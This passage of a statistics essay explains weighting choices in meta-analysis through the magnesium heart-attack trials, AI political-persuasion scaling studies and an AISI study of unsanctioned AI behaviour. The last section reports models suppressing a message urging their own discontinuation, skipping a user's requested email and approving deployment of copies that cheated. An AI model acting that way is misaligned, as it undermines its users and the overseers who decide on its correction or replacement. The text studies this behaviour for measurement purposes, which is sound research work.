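Solon, Haider and Wooldridge also recommend reporting both weighted and unweighted results, since a large gap between them can be a sign that the regression omits something important. In the five-model example, the gap between +5.0 and −2.2 could mean that the true relationship is curved, that the three middle models share a feature that lowers the rate as they become more capable, or that models differ by several points for unrelated reasons. More samples from models 1 and 5 would show whether their rates of 10% and 40% are accurate, but distinguishing between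 these explanations would require testing more models.

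## The magnesium trials: a medical verdict that depended on the weights

Random-effects weighting gave the more cautious answer in the five-model example, but it gave the bolder one in a well-known medical case. It suggested that magnesium cut deaths after a heart attack by almost half, even when the data included a trial of 58,050 patients that showed no benefit.

### From seven small trials to ISIS-4

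Magnesium was a plausible treatment for heart attacks. *Intravenous magnesium for acute myocardial infarction*, a Cochrane review by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2007), cites earlier research suggesting that magnesium widens the coronary arteries, makes dangerous heart rhythms less likely and limits the damage that can follow when blood flow returns to the heart. During the 1980s, researchers ran several small trials that randomly assigned patients to intravenous magnesium or a control group.

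*Effects of intravenous magnesium in suspected acute myocardial infarction* (Teo, Yusuf and colleagues, 1991) combined seven trials with 1,301 patients. Of the 657 patients assigned to magnesium, 25 died (3.8%), compared with 53 of the 644 controls (8.2%). A larger trial in Leicester, LIMIT-2, followed in 1992. Of its 2,316 patients, 90 died with magnesium and 118 without. A year later, an updated meta-analysis recommended that doctors adopt magnesium without delay as an "effective, safe, simple and inexpensive" treatment.

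The ISIS-4 results appeared in 1995. Of the 29,011 patients assigned to magnesium, 2,216 died within five weeks (7.6%), compared with 2,103 of the 29,039 controls (7.2%). In *Misleading meta-analysis*, Egger and Davey Smith (1995) treated the case as a rare chance to examine a "false positive meta-analysis", since researchers seldom check a meta-analysis with a trial of this size.

### Two answers from sixteen trials

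Sterne's *An introduction to meta-analysis in Stata* pools ISIS-4 with 15 smaller trials, using both fixed-effect and random-effects weighting. The table adds results for equal weighting and sample pooling, calculated from the same death counts. The risk ratio is the death rate with magnesium divided by the death rate without it, so a value below 1 favours magnesium.

| Scheme | Weight of ISIS-4 | Weight of LIMIT-2 | Weight of the other 14 trials | Pooled risk ratio (95% interval) |
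|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 6.3% | 6.3% | 87.5% | 0.39 |
| Sample pooling | 92.7% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 1.00 |
| Fixed-effect weighting | 89.8% | 5.0% | 5.2% | 1.01 (0.95–1.06) |
| Random-effects weighting | 17.7% | 16.2% | 66.1% | 0.53 (0.38–0.75) |

The fixed-effect row uses Mantel–Haenszel weights, which work better than inverse-variance weights when deaths are few. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) note in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* that the two methods otherwise give similar estimates. Here, inverse-variance weighting gives ISIS-4 93% of the weight, and the pooled risk ratio is again 1.01.

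The 14 smallest trials had only 2,241 patients and 169 deaths between them. Random-effects weighting gives them two thirds of the weight, and the pooled result is a large, statistically significant benefit.

More trials didn't settle the matter. Li and colleagues pooled deaths from 22 trials with 72,476 patients, including a second large trial called MAGIC. They reported odds ratios, which are close to risk ratios when deaths are uncommon. The fixed-effect odds ratio was 0.99 (0.94–1.04), with 72% of the weight on ISIS-4, and the random-effects odds ratio was 0.66 (0.53–0.82). In the same review, magnesium significantly increased heart failure in the fixed-effect analysis (1.07, 1.03–1.11) but not in the random-effects analysis (0.95, 0.81–1.10).

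Before ISIS-4, comparing the two weighting schemes would have raised little suspicion. In *The interpretation of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, eight reviewers judged a series of meta-analyses of the magnesium trials, each with more trials than the last. The fixed-effect and random-effects odds ratios were similar and all statistically significant with 3, 5 and 10 trials, but they diverged once ISIS-4 was included. Two weighting schemes can easily agree when all the studies are small and share the same fault.

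### Why ISIS-4 lost most of its weight

Meta-analysts usually work with the logarithm of the risk ratio. On that scale, the sampling variance is about 0.0009 for ISIS-4 and 0.018 for LIMIT-2, so inverse-variance weighting gives ISIS-4 about 21 times the weight of LIMIT-2. The random-effects weights that Sterne reports imply a between-trial variance τ² of about 0.175. Random-effects weighting adds this to both variances, which gives 0.176 and 0.193. ISIS-4 then has only 1.1 times the weight of LIMIT-2, although it had 25 times as many patients.

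Recruiting more patients would barely have increased ISIS-4's weight. With the same τ², an infinitely large ISIS-4 would have received 17.8% of the weight instead of 17.7%. Its disagreement with the other trials also lowered its weight, because it raised the estimate of τ² from about 0.11 to 0.175 and made the weights more equal. The random-effects risk ratio is 0.48 for the other 15 trials and only rises to 0.53 when ISIS-4 is included, although ISIS-4 added 58,050 patients and showed no sign of benefit.

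Random-effects weighting is reasonable if the true effect of magnesium differs between settings, since ISIS-4 then covers only one of 16 settings. But if small trials tend to exaggerate the benefit, the method gives most of the weight to the exaggerated results.

Selective publication can cause such exaggeration. One of the small trials had 135 patients in each group and a standard error of 0.37 on the log scale, so a result favouring magnesium would be statistically significant only if the risk ratio was below about 0.48. For ISIS-4, a risk ratio below about 0.94 would have been enough. If researchers and journals are less likely to publish non-significant results, the published small trials will show large benefits even if the treatment does nothing.

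### Different patients or biased trials?

Some cardiologists argued instead that the small trials had tested magnesium under better conditions. Patients in ISIS-4 received it later on average than those in LIMIT-2, and after treatment with clot-dissolving drugs had begun. About 70% of ISIS-4 patients received those drugs, compared with 35% in LIMIT-2. Animal experiments made this argument credible, because magnesium protected the animals' hearts only if it was present around the time blood flow returned. Cochrane's handbook for reviewers points out that small, early trials may also recruit patients at higher risk, who have more to gain.

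Li and colleagues checked the timing by splitting the data:

| Time from first symptoms to hospital admission | Fixed-effect odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Under 6 hours | 1.00 (0.93–1.08) |
| 6 hours or more | 1.06 (0.97–1.15) |
| Mixed or not reported | 0.55 (0.44–0.69) |

Early treatment showed no clear benefit in either a fixed-effect or a random-effects analysis. The benefit was concentrated in 13 trials, most of them very small, that did not report timing in a usable form. Li and colleagues concluded that timing was not a plausible explanation and suggested that weaker trials tended to produce the significant effects.

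MAGIC was a more direct test. It treated 6,213 high-risk patients within six hours of their first symptoms, and more than two thirds of them received no treatment to reopen the blocked artery. The death rate was 15.3% with magnesium and 15.2% without. This is strong evidence that the result of ISIS-4 was not due to late treatment, low-risk patients or clot-dissolving drugs.

The dose is harder to rule out. In trials that gave less than 75 millimoles in the first 24 hours, the odds ratio was 0.59 (0.49–0.70), while at higher doses it was 1.04 (0.99–1.11). Results were consistent within each group. However, ISIS-4 and MAGIC both used high doses, so comparing doses also largely means comparing large trials with small ones. The infusions in ISIS-4 and LIMIT-2 also differed by only about a tenth (72 and 65 millimoles). Li and colleagues thought it implausible that magnesium would work only at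 low doses, but they left the question open.

Nyaga and Arbyn (2024), in *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data*, argue that reviewers should not ignore the smaller trials. Their best-fitting statistical model separates ISIS-4 and MAGIC, with an odds ratio of 1.05 (0.99–1.11), from the remaining trials, with 0.59 (0.49–0.70). They interpret the two groups as populations that respond differently to magnesium. But they separated the two large trials because these fitted the earlier models badly, so the improved fit is not independent evidence for two populations. Bias in the small trials would produce the same split. The patients' risk also appears to have been similar in both groups, since the estimated death rate among controls was about 10% in the two large trials and 9% in the others.

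The debate continues. *The impact of magnesium sulfate administration on outcomes in ICU patients* reports a 45% lower hazard of death among intensive-care patients who received magnesium. The study used hospital records and did not assign treatment at random, so the treated patients may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis did not account for.

### Funnel plots and regression on the standard error

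A funnel plot shows each study as a point, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Precise studies cluster near the top and imprecise ones spread out below, so without bias the points form a symmetrical upside-down funnel. *Funnel plots for detecting bias in meta-analysis* (2001) recommends the standard error for the vertical axis, partly because it makes the funnel's expected limits straight lines. In the magnesium plot, small trials with unfavourable results are missing, and the more extensive search by Li and colleagues found no additional trials of this kind.

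Statisticians call this pattern a small-study effect, meaning that small studies tend to give different results from large ones. Cochrane's handbook lists unpublished results as one possible cause, along with poor methods in small trials, real differences between small and large trials, chance and mathematical artefacts. Contour lines for statistical significance can help tell these apart. Selective publication is a more likely explanation if the missing studies would have fallen in the non-significant area, while another cause is more likely if they would have been significant.

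The visual check is subjective, so Egger and colleagues proposed a regression of the effects on their standard errors, with inverse-variance weights:

yᵢ = a + b × SEᵢ

The slope b should be near zero if small and large studies give similar results. The intercept a is the predicted effect for a study so large that its standard error is zero. The standard error of a log odds ratio depends partly on the odds ratio itself, which can create a slope where there is no small-study effect. Sterne therefore used a modified version of the test, by Harbord and colleagues, that largely avoids this problem.

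For the 15 trials without ISIS-4, the slope was −1.21 (p = 0.016), so the small trials already differed from the larger ones before ISIS-4 was added. The intercept, which extrapolates from these trials to a very large one, corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.82, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.22. That estimate is compatible with no effect.

Cochrane's handbook advises against using the test with fewer than ten studies, and warns that even Harbord's version can give false alarms when the true effects vary substantially. A significant slope also doesn't identify the cause of the asymmetry.

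A more careful random-effects interval might also have tempered the early enthusiasm for magnesium. *A Unified Method for Improved Inference in Random-effects Meta-analysis* (2017) reanalyses the data from Teo and colleagues with a simulation-based method. Its interval includes the possibility of no effect, which the intervals from five other methods, including the Knapp–Hartung correction, exclude. The new method does not correct for publication bias, but its wider interval reflects the uncertainty that remains after only seven small trials.

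### Keeping the weights and widening the interval

Masayuki Henmi and John Copas proposed a compromise between the two kinds of weighting. Their method keeps the inverse-variance estimate, in which small studies have little influence, but calculates its uncertainty as if the true effects vary. It uses the formula that gave the true standard errors in the five-model example, Σ cᵢ²(vᵢ + τ²), where cᵢ is now each study's share of the weight.

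Henmi and Copas also replaced the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a more accurate one that depends on the amount of variation between studies. Analysts can use the method without first detecting publication bias. *A confidence interval robust to publication bias for random-effects meta-analysis* (2020) develops a related interval for meta-analyses with few studies, prompted by trials of a drug for children with liver transplants.

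Nyaga and Arbyn applied a similar method, IVhet, to the trials in the Cochrane review. The odds ratio stayed at 0.99, but the standard error rose from 0.025 to 0.11 and the interval widened from 0.94–1.05 to 0.79–1.24. Magnesium could therefore have a moderate benefit or a moderate harm, so we can no longer conclude that it has almost no effect.

The interval becomes very wide when one study has nearly all the weight, because the other studies have too little weight to average out its difference from them. For Sterne's 16 trials, the formula above gives a risk ratio of 1.01 with an interval from about 0.5 to 2.2, which is too wide to guide treatment. The interval also overstates the uncertainty if the trials vary because of bias in the small ones rather than real differences in the effect of magnesium.

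Other remedies rely on stronger assumptions. "Trim and fill" adds imaginary studies until the funnel plot is symmetrical, which is right only if the plot should have been symmetrical. Julian Higgins and David Spiegelhalter combined a random-effects analysis with a sceptical prior, an initial assumption that large benefits are unlikely. Their result was not significant, whether or not they included ISIS-4. Cochrane's handbook recommends comparing the fixed-effect and random-effects estimates. If they differ, reviewers should ask whether the treatment could really have worked better in the small studies, and consider limiting the analysis to the larger, more rigorous ones.

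### When sample size is related to the result

Changing the weights cannot remove bias already in the estimates, because the pooled estimate's bias is the weighted average of the individual studies' biases.

The average standard error of the 16 trials is 0.75 under equal weighting, 0.45 under random-effects weighting and 0.05 under inverse-variance weighting. If magnesium had no effect and the bias in each trial were −1.21 times its standard error (the slope Sterne found without ISIS-4), the risk ratios would be roughly 0.40, 0.58 and 0.94. The actual ones are 0.39, 0.53 and 1.01. A small-study bias of this size could therefore explain the apparent benefit, but so could a real difference between small and large trials.

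Inverse-variance weighting does best here only because the bias shrinks as the trials get larger. It would do worst if the largest samples were the most biased. This could happen if researchers collected extra samples from AI models whose first results looked alarming, or if an adaptive stopping rule made the sample size depend on the measured rate. No weighting scheme is safe in these cases unless the analyst knows how sample size and result are related. A plot of each model's estimate against its standard error may reveal a link, but with fewer than about ten models, a real link will be hard to distinguish from chance.

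## Does persuasiveness grow with model size? Two studies with uneven groups

The magnesium trials differed in size because separate teams ran them, but a single team running an AI persuasion experiment may also assign very uneven numbers of people to its models. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger language models write more persuasive political messages. The largest models had seven times as many readers as the smallest ones.

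The experiment ran in April and May 2024 with 25,982 US adults. Twenty-four models each wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten policy issues, such as abolishing the electoral college or allowing assisted suicide, for a total of 720 messages. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The largest were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Their sizes are secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each. To make the other 22 models comparable, the researchers fine-tuned them on the same 10,000 examples of following instructions.

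Each participant read one message or none, then rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect of a message is the difference, in points, between its readers' average rating and the average rating of a control group that read nothing.

The study randomly assigned 75% of participants to an AI message, 5% to a human-written one and 20% to the control group. It randomly split the AI readers equally among four size groups, and then equally among the models in each group. The 14 small models therefore had about 350 readers each, the six medium ones about 810, and the four largest about 2,400. Larger models had more readers, but the number didn't depend on how persuasive a model turned out to be, so there is no reason to expect the kind of small-study bias that the magnesium trials probably had.

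### Readers, messages, models and issues

The analysis had two stages. In the first, the researchers estimated the effect of each of the 720 messages with a regression that adjusted for the participants' party, ideology and political knowledge. In the second, they fitted a random-effects meta-regression to those 720 effects. In simplified form:

effect = (a + issue) + (b + issue slope) × log(size) + model + message + sampling error

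Here a is the average effect for a model of average size, and b is the average slope against the natural logarithm of the number of parameters. The other terms are random effects, included because some issues are easier to persuade people about, some models are more or less persuasive than their size suggests, and some messages are better written. Size may also matter more on some issues than on others.

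The average effect was 5.77 points. The slope was 1.26 points per unit of log size, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.87. The standard deviations of the random effects were:

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 3.42 points | 2.86–3.98 |
| Models, after accounting for size | 0.98 points | 0.11–1.77 |
| Issues, average effect | 2.32 points | 1.21–4.41 |
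| Issues, slope | 0.87 points per log unit | 0.52–1.56 |

The second stage also had to account for shared control groups, because all 72 AI messages on an issue are compared with the same group of about 520 people. If the answers in that group have a standard deviation of 25 points, their average has a standard error of 1.1 points. When the average happens to be a point too low, all 72 messages look a point too persuasive.

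Treating the 720 effects as independent would mean assuming that control-group errors mostly cancel out, but there are only ten control groups. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore included the covariances between effects on the same issue in the meta-regression, along with the variances. This matters more for the average effect than for the slope, because an error in a control group shifts the estimates for small and large models by the same amount.

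### How a weight ratio of 7 to 1 becomes 2 to 1

As a simplified example of how the random effects change the weights, suppose again that individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, so the variance is 625. A small model with 348 readers then has a sampling variance of 625/348 = 1.80, and a large one with 2,436 readers has 625/2,436 = 0.26. Inverse-variance weighting gives the large model seven times the weight of the small one because it has seven times as many readers.

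But each model is represented by only 30 messages. If the messages vary with a standard deviation of 3.42, their average has a variance of 3.42²/30 = 0.39. Adding readers doesn't reduce this variance, because they read the same 30 messages. For the largest models, it is a bigger source of error than the readers. It reduces the effective number of readers from 2,436 to about 970, just as questions about a shared passage carry less information than separate questions.

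The between-model variance adds 0.98² = 0.96. The total variance is then 1.80 + 0.39 + 0.96 = 3.15 for a small model and 0.26 + 0.39 + 0.96 = 1.61 for a large one, so the ratio of their weights falls to about 2 to 1.

| Size group | Models | Readers per model | Equal weighting | Inverse-variance weighting | With message and model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 7 billion) | 14 | 348 | 58% | 25% | 46% |
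| Medium (9–40 billion) | 6 | 812 | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| Four largest | 4 | 2,436 | 17% | 50% | 25% |

The last three columns give each group's share of the total weight. With inverse-variance weighting, four of the 24 models would supply half of the evidence about the trend. Adding the extra variances reduces their share to a quarter.

This calculation leaves out the issue effects and the shared control groups. Both largely cancel when comparing models, since every model wrote about all ten issues and was compared with the same controls. The ratio depends little on the assumed standard deviation of 25, and would be 2.3 to 1 if that were 30. It is more sensitive to the between-model standard deviation: at the ends of that figure's interval (0.11 and 1.77), the ratio would be 3.3 to 1 and 1.4 to 1, respectively.

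### Ten issues limit the precision of the slope

The published interval for the slope implies a standard error of about 0.31, most of which comes from differences between issues. The issue slopes have a standard deviation of 0.87, so the average of ten has a standard error of 0.87/√10 = 0.28, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the slope's total variance. Adding issues would have narrowed the interval a lot, whereas more readers or models would have narrowed it only slightly.

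Which standard error to use again depends on the estimand. It would be about 0.15 for the average slope on these ten issues alone, but 0.31 is better for political issues in general, if the ten are reasonably typical.

*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, the same group's first release of this work in 2024, shows how much the issues differed. Messages about affirmative action had small effects that barely grew with model size, while messages about veterans' healthcare had larger effects that grew more. Model size may multiply persuasiveness by a similar factor on every issue, which would produce larger gains in points where the effect is larger. The estimated correlation between an issue's average effect and its slope was 0.35, but the interval ran from −0.43 to 0.86, which is too wide to tell whether this explanation is right.

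### Does the curve flatten?

A slope of 1.26 per natural-log unit is about 0.9 points for each doubling of size, or 2.9 points for each tenfold increase. On this curve, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds 2.9 points, and the next 2.9 points require another 630 billion parameters. Each added parameter therefore contributes less as models grow, though the curve has no upper limit.

The 2024 preprint called this a log scaling law. The published version dropped the phrase and compared the logarithmic curve with four others. A log-logistic curve, which is S-shaped against log size and levels off at the top, fitted best. It scored 9.4 lower than the logarithmic curve on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters and for which lower is better. By a common rule of thumb, that difference is substantial evidence for the log-logistic curve.

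However, this comparison used different weights. To make the more complicated curves easier to fit, the researchers dropped the random effects and fitted the curves directly to individual answers, which amounts to sample pooling. About half of the people who read an AI message read one from the four largest models, so those four had about half of the influence on the curve. The AIC also treated about 19,500 readers as independent, although there were only 24 models and readers of the same model have correlated errors, like residents of the same state in Dickens's argument.

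The researchers also tested each curve by predicting the result for a model they had left out, which is a more relevant test. The two curves predicted almost equally well, with an average error of 1.40 points for the log-logistic curve and 1.47 for the logarithmic one. In the main meta-regression, which had separate random effects for models and messages, adding a quadratic or cubic term did not significantly improve the fit.

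Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. The log-logistic curve implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, while extending the logarithmic slope gives a difference of 2.9 points. Hackenburg and colleagues say a power law could imply gains of as much as 5 points for future models. Only two models are at the top of the range, and their sizes are assumed, so the data can't show which forecast is right.

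### Larger models and basic competence

Some of the smallest models wrote messages that made little sense or drifted off topic. The researchers scored every message from 0 to 3, with one point each for being legible, being about the right issue and arguing for the right side. The commercial models scored a perfect 3. Models that averaged 2 or less had no estimated persuasive effect. When the researchers added this "task completion" score to the meta-regression, the slope for model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

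The original slope could still be right. It measures whether larger models are more persuasive, while the adjusted slope measures whether they are more persuasive than smaller models that complete the task equally well. If larger models persuade better because they write coherent, relevant text, adjusting for task completion removes part of the effect the original slope was supposed to measure.

The second question is also much harder to answer, because size and task completion rise together and there are only 24 models to separate their effects, however many people read the messages. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that they did not randomly assign either feature, so something unmeasured could explain the pattern. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about extending the trend to larger models, since the best models already have perfect task completion scores.

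### The second study: conversations instead of messages

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Most participants in the treatment groups discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models instructed to change the participant's mind. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

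This design largely avoids the problem of having only 30 messages per model. Each participant has a different conversation, so chance differences in argument quality average out as n grows.

The researchers measured scale by the computation used in a model's initial training rather than by its number of parameters. They also distinguished the models they had trained for conversation themselves, using the same 100,000 examples each time, from those that companies had trained by their own, mostly secret methods.

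The analysis first estimated each model's effect in each experiment, then fitted a Bayesian meta-regression to those estimates. The regression gave each experiment its own baseline (a study effect) because the experiments used different participants and issues. The slopes below are in points per tenfold increase in computation. The last column counts a model once for each experiment it appeared in.

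| Models | Slope | 95% interval | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 | 22 |
| Uniformly trained | +1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 | 12 |
| Developer-trained | +0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 | 10 |

The two studies' slopes can't be compared directly, because 1.26 is per natural-log unit and 1.59 is per factor of ten. Converted to the same unit, the first study's slope is 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters, so the straight-line trend was steeper for messages than for conversations. A preprint of the second study had suggested that conversation might benefit more from scale. But the first study included much smaller models, some of which could barely write a message, and the two studies measured scale differently, so these results are weak evidence about which format gains more.

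### What the pooled slope of 1.59 means

When each experiment has its own baseline, only comparisons between models in the same experiment contribute to the slope. Training computation differed by a factor of about 5,000 among the models in the first experiment, but only about 12 among those in the third. If all 22 estimates had equal weight, the first experiment would supply about 76% of the information about the slope, the second 20%, and the third, which compared the most advanced models, less than 5%.

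The pooled slope therefore comes mostly from uniformly trained models, which made up 10 of the 13 in the first experiment. An inverse-variance average of the two subgroup slopes would give the uniformly trained group about 93% of the weight and come to 1.72, close to the published 1.59. An equal average would be about 1.1. Every model in the study belongs to one group or the other, so neither average describes an actual kind of model.

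Each subgroup slope has a clearer meaning. The slope of 1.83 for the uniformly trained models is a good estimate of the effect of scale when later training stays the same. The slope for the developer-trained models measures whether larger commercial products tend to be more persuasive in practice, and the data are consistent with anything from a moderate decline to a rise as steep as in the other group.

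The slopes may not differ. The estimated difference was −1.39, with an interval from −2.72 to −0.11 that only just excludes zero, and the researchers preregistered the pooled analysis but not the separate slopes. On the other hand, the pooled interval is wider than the one for uniformly trained models alone, even though it uses almost twice as many estimates, because the scatter added by the commercial models outweighed the extra data.

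The interval for the developer-trained models is 3.7 times as wide as the other group's. Part of the reason is that these models cover a narrower range of scale within each experiment, which alone would make the interval about 1.8 times as wide. The rest comes mainly from differences between models that scale doesn't explain.

The clearest example is GPT-4o, whose August 2024 version had an effect of 8.62 points and whose March 2025 version had an effect of 11.76, although the two were thought to be equal in scale. GPT-4.5 (10.51) and Grok-3 (9.05) were thought to be considerably larger. A line fitted to these two larger models and the older GPT-4o rises by about 0.7 points per tenfold increase in computation, but it falls by about 2.4 points if the newer GPT-4o replaces the older one.

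Resolving this would take more models, not more participants. The difference between GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o was 1.25 points with a p-value of 0.004, which implies a standard error of only about 0.4. The models' effects are already known fairly precisely, so any reasonable weighting scheme would give them similar weights. The horizontal positions are also uncertain, because the researchers had to rely on outside estimates of computation for models whose developers don't disclose it. For GPT-4.5, they multiplied an estimate for GPT-4 by ten. The usual weights don't account for such errors.

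The choice of slope affects one of the study's main conclusions. In a direct comparison, the newer GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the older one. That is more than the 3.19 points the pooled slope predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation, so Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that differences in later training can outweigh such an increase. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), presents this as evidence that later training matters more than scale.

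With the slope for uniformly trained models, though, the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase is 3.66 points, slightly more than the 3.50-point difference between the two GPT-4o versions. With the slope for developer-trained models, it is only 0.64. The interval around the pooled prediction runs from about 2.1 to 4.3, so the difference between the versions is about the same size as that prediction. The difference is still large for a change in training alone, whether the prediction falls above or below 3.50.

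Differences between issues may also add more uncertainty than the pooled interval shows. The part of the first experiment that measured the scaling trend used only ten issues, and the meta-regression had no separate slope for each one. In the message study, issue slopes varied with a standard deviation of 2.0 points per tenfold increase in parameters. If they varied that much here, using ten issues would by itself give the first experiment's slope a standard error of about 0.6, while the published interval for all three experiments implies 0.27. The interval may be about right for the issues tested but too narrow for political issues in general.

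### Comparing models across published studies

Each study assigned people to models at random and tested every model on the same issues with the same questions. A reviewer who combines separate publications has to compare models that different teams tested in different ways.

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combines seven studies that compared AI models with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants and gave 12 effect estimates. The random-effects average was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. About 76% of the variation between the estimates was beyond what sampling noise would explain.

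The sample size for comparing models is the 12 effects, which the reviewers had to split into three groups. Five effects came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, four from GPT-4 models and three from Claude models. On its own, the type of model made no significant difference. GPT-3 models did slightly worse than GPT-4 models, with a difference of −0.06 standard deviations (interval −0.25 to 0.12).

The sign reversed when the reviewers also adjusted for the topic and for whether people read a single message or had a conversation. The older GPT-3 models then appeared more persuasive than the GPT-4 models by 0.22 standard deviations (0.02 to 0.42), a statistically significant difference.

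The reversal is based on very little evidence. All five GPT-3 effects came from single messages, and all three Claude effects came from conversations. Only GPT-4 was tested in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health. GPT-3 and GPT-4 therefore overlap only in single messages about health. Given how the adjusted analysis is set up, its estimate of the difference between these two models depends entirely on four effects from two papers, one on vaccination messages by GPT-3 and the other on health stories by GPT-4.

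These papers used different human texts for comparison and measured different outcomes. The vaccination paper measured how effective people thought the messages were, and the paper on stories measured support for policies and what people intended to do. Any of these differences could produce a gap of 0.22, and no choice of weights could separate them from the effect of the model. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the adjusted analysis may be overfitted, since it estimates six coefficients from 12 effects.

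Experiments that randomize these features show how much they can matter. In the *Science* study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single message from it, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. Telling them beforehand that the model was biased against their party reduced its corrective effect by 28%. The experiment tested only one model, so it cannot show whether persuasiveness grows with size, but it does show that two studies can get quite different results for the same model if they describe it to participants differently.

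## Unsanctioned behaviour in 23 models: 628,653 unevenly spread samples

In the first persuasion study, every model wrote about the same ten issues, however many readers it had. In the UK AI Security Institute's study of unsanctioned behaviour, models differed in the mix of situations they faced as well as in n, and a difference in mix can reverse a ranking. Järviniemi and colleagues tested 23 models in 11 environments and collected 628,653 samples, from 7,557 for GPT-5 to 60,281 for Llama 3.3 70B. The number of samples for each pairing of model and environment ranged from 122 to 9,844.

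### How the experiment worked

The researchers define unsanctioned behaviour as a model acting on its own in a way that violates norms or human intentions. Each environment is a simulated job in which the model can do this. An assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. An email assistant can fail to send a message its user asked for. A model reviewing transcripts from copies of itself can recommend deployment even though the copies cheated on their tasks. The 11 environments come from six basic scenarios, three of which have two or three variants.

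The first versions of the environments produced almost no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers modified them until it appeared. They tested the changes on randomly chosen models and conditions. If they had always included a threat to the model while tuning an environment, removing the threat would probably have lowered the rate simply because the environment had been tuned with it present. The rates still come from situations designed to produce the behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

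Within each environment, the researchers randomly and independently varied 12 factors. Six of these are "strategic", meaning that they should matter to a model pursuing goals of its own, such as a conflict between its goals and those of the humans, a threat to replace it, or human review of its actions. The other six include instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, the amount of irrelevant content and the date. The statistical model is a logistic regression:

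log-odds of the behaviour = b(model, environment) + c₁(factor 1) + … + c₁₂(factor 12)

The log-odds of a rate p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Each pair of model and environment has its own baseline b, and each c measures how much a factor raises or lowers the log-odds. The researchers fitted the regression with the HiBayES package, using weak starting assumptions about the baselines (centred on a rate of about 5%) and the effects (centred on zero).

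### GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 swap places

Järviniemi and colleagues publish the counts for every pair of model and environment. By these counts, GPT-4o showed unsanctioned behaviour in 28.9% of all its samples and Claude Opus 4.1 in 19.6%. But weighting each of the 11 environments equally gives average rates of 18.6% for GPT-4o and 23.6% for Opus 4.1.

| Environments | GPT-4o: share of samples | GPT-4o: rate | Opus 4.1: share of samples | Opus 4.1: rate |
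|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing copies' transcripts; compiling a security review | 28% | 90% | 8% | 29% |
| Fake request from the Department of Justice | 18% | 3% | 38% | 2% |
| Other eight | 54% | 6% | 54% | 30% |

GPT-4o had a large share of its samples in the two environments in the first row, which account for 87% of its cases. Opus 4.1 had 9,066 of its 24,002 samples in an environment where it almost never showed the behaviour. If Opus 4.1 had the same rate in each environment but GPT-4o's spread of samples, its pooled rate would be 29.4%, slightly above GPT-4o's.

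This is closely related to Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains that a group's overall rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates, and that the weights can differ between groups. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, the share of people with known cases who died was higher in China than in Italy within every age group, but higher in Italy overall because its known cases were older.

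In the strict version of the paradox, one model's rate is at least as high as the other's in every subgroup, but its pooled rate is lower. GPT-4o and Opus 4.1 don't meet this condition, because Opus 4.1 has the higher rate in only eight of the 11 environments. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 do. The rate for o3 is higher in four environments and both models are at zero in the other seven, yet the pooled rate is 7.8% for o3 and 9.0% for GPT-5. All of GPT-5's cases came from compiling the security review, which made up 30% of its samples but only 14% of o3's. Weighting the environments equally gives 4.7% for o3 and 2.7% for GPT-5.

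A strict reversal is impossible if both groups have the same mix of subgroups. Equal weighting imposes such a mix after the data are in, and so does any other set of environment weights that is the same for every model. For o3 and GPT-5, all such weights give o3 a rate at least as high as GPT-5's. For GPT-4o and Opus 4.1, the order depends on the weights:

| Weighting | GPT-4o | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
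| Sample pooling | 28.9% | 19.6% |
| 11 environments equal | 18.6% | 23.6% |
| Square-root weights (explained below) | 21.3% | 21.1% |
| Six basic scenarios equal | 23.8% | 18.4% |
| Seven less ambiguous environments equal | 16.1% | 33.7% |

The last row leaves out four environments where Järviniemi and colleagues consider it debatable whether the behaviour went against human intentions. In one of them, the review of copies' transcripts, many models failed to read all the transcripts, so their recommendations to deploy may reflect carelessness. In the remaining seven environments, Opus 4.1 has the higher rate even with sample pooling (35.8% against 27.8%).

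The right weighting depends on which situations the average should represent. For these 11 environments alone, each model's equal-weight average is precise, with a standard error from sampling noise of about 0.3 points at most. For workplace situations in general, the 5.1-point difference between GPT-4o and Opus 4.1 has a standard error of about 12 points, even if the environments count as independent. GPT-4o's rate is 75 points higher than Opus 4.1's in one environment and 70 points lower in another. Collecting more samples from the same environments would barely help determine which model is worse overall.

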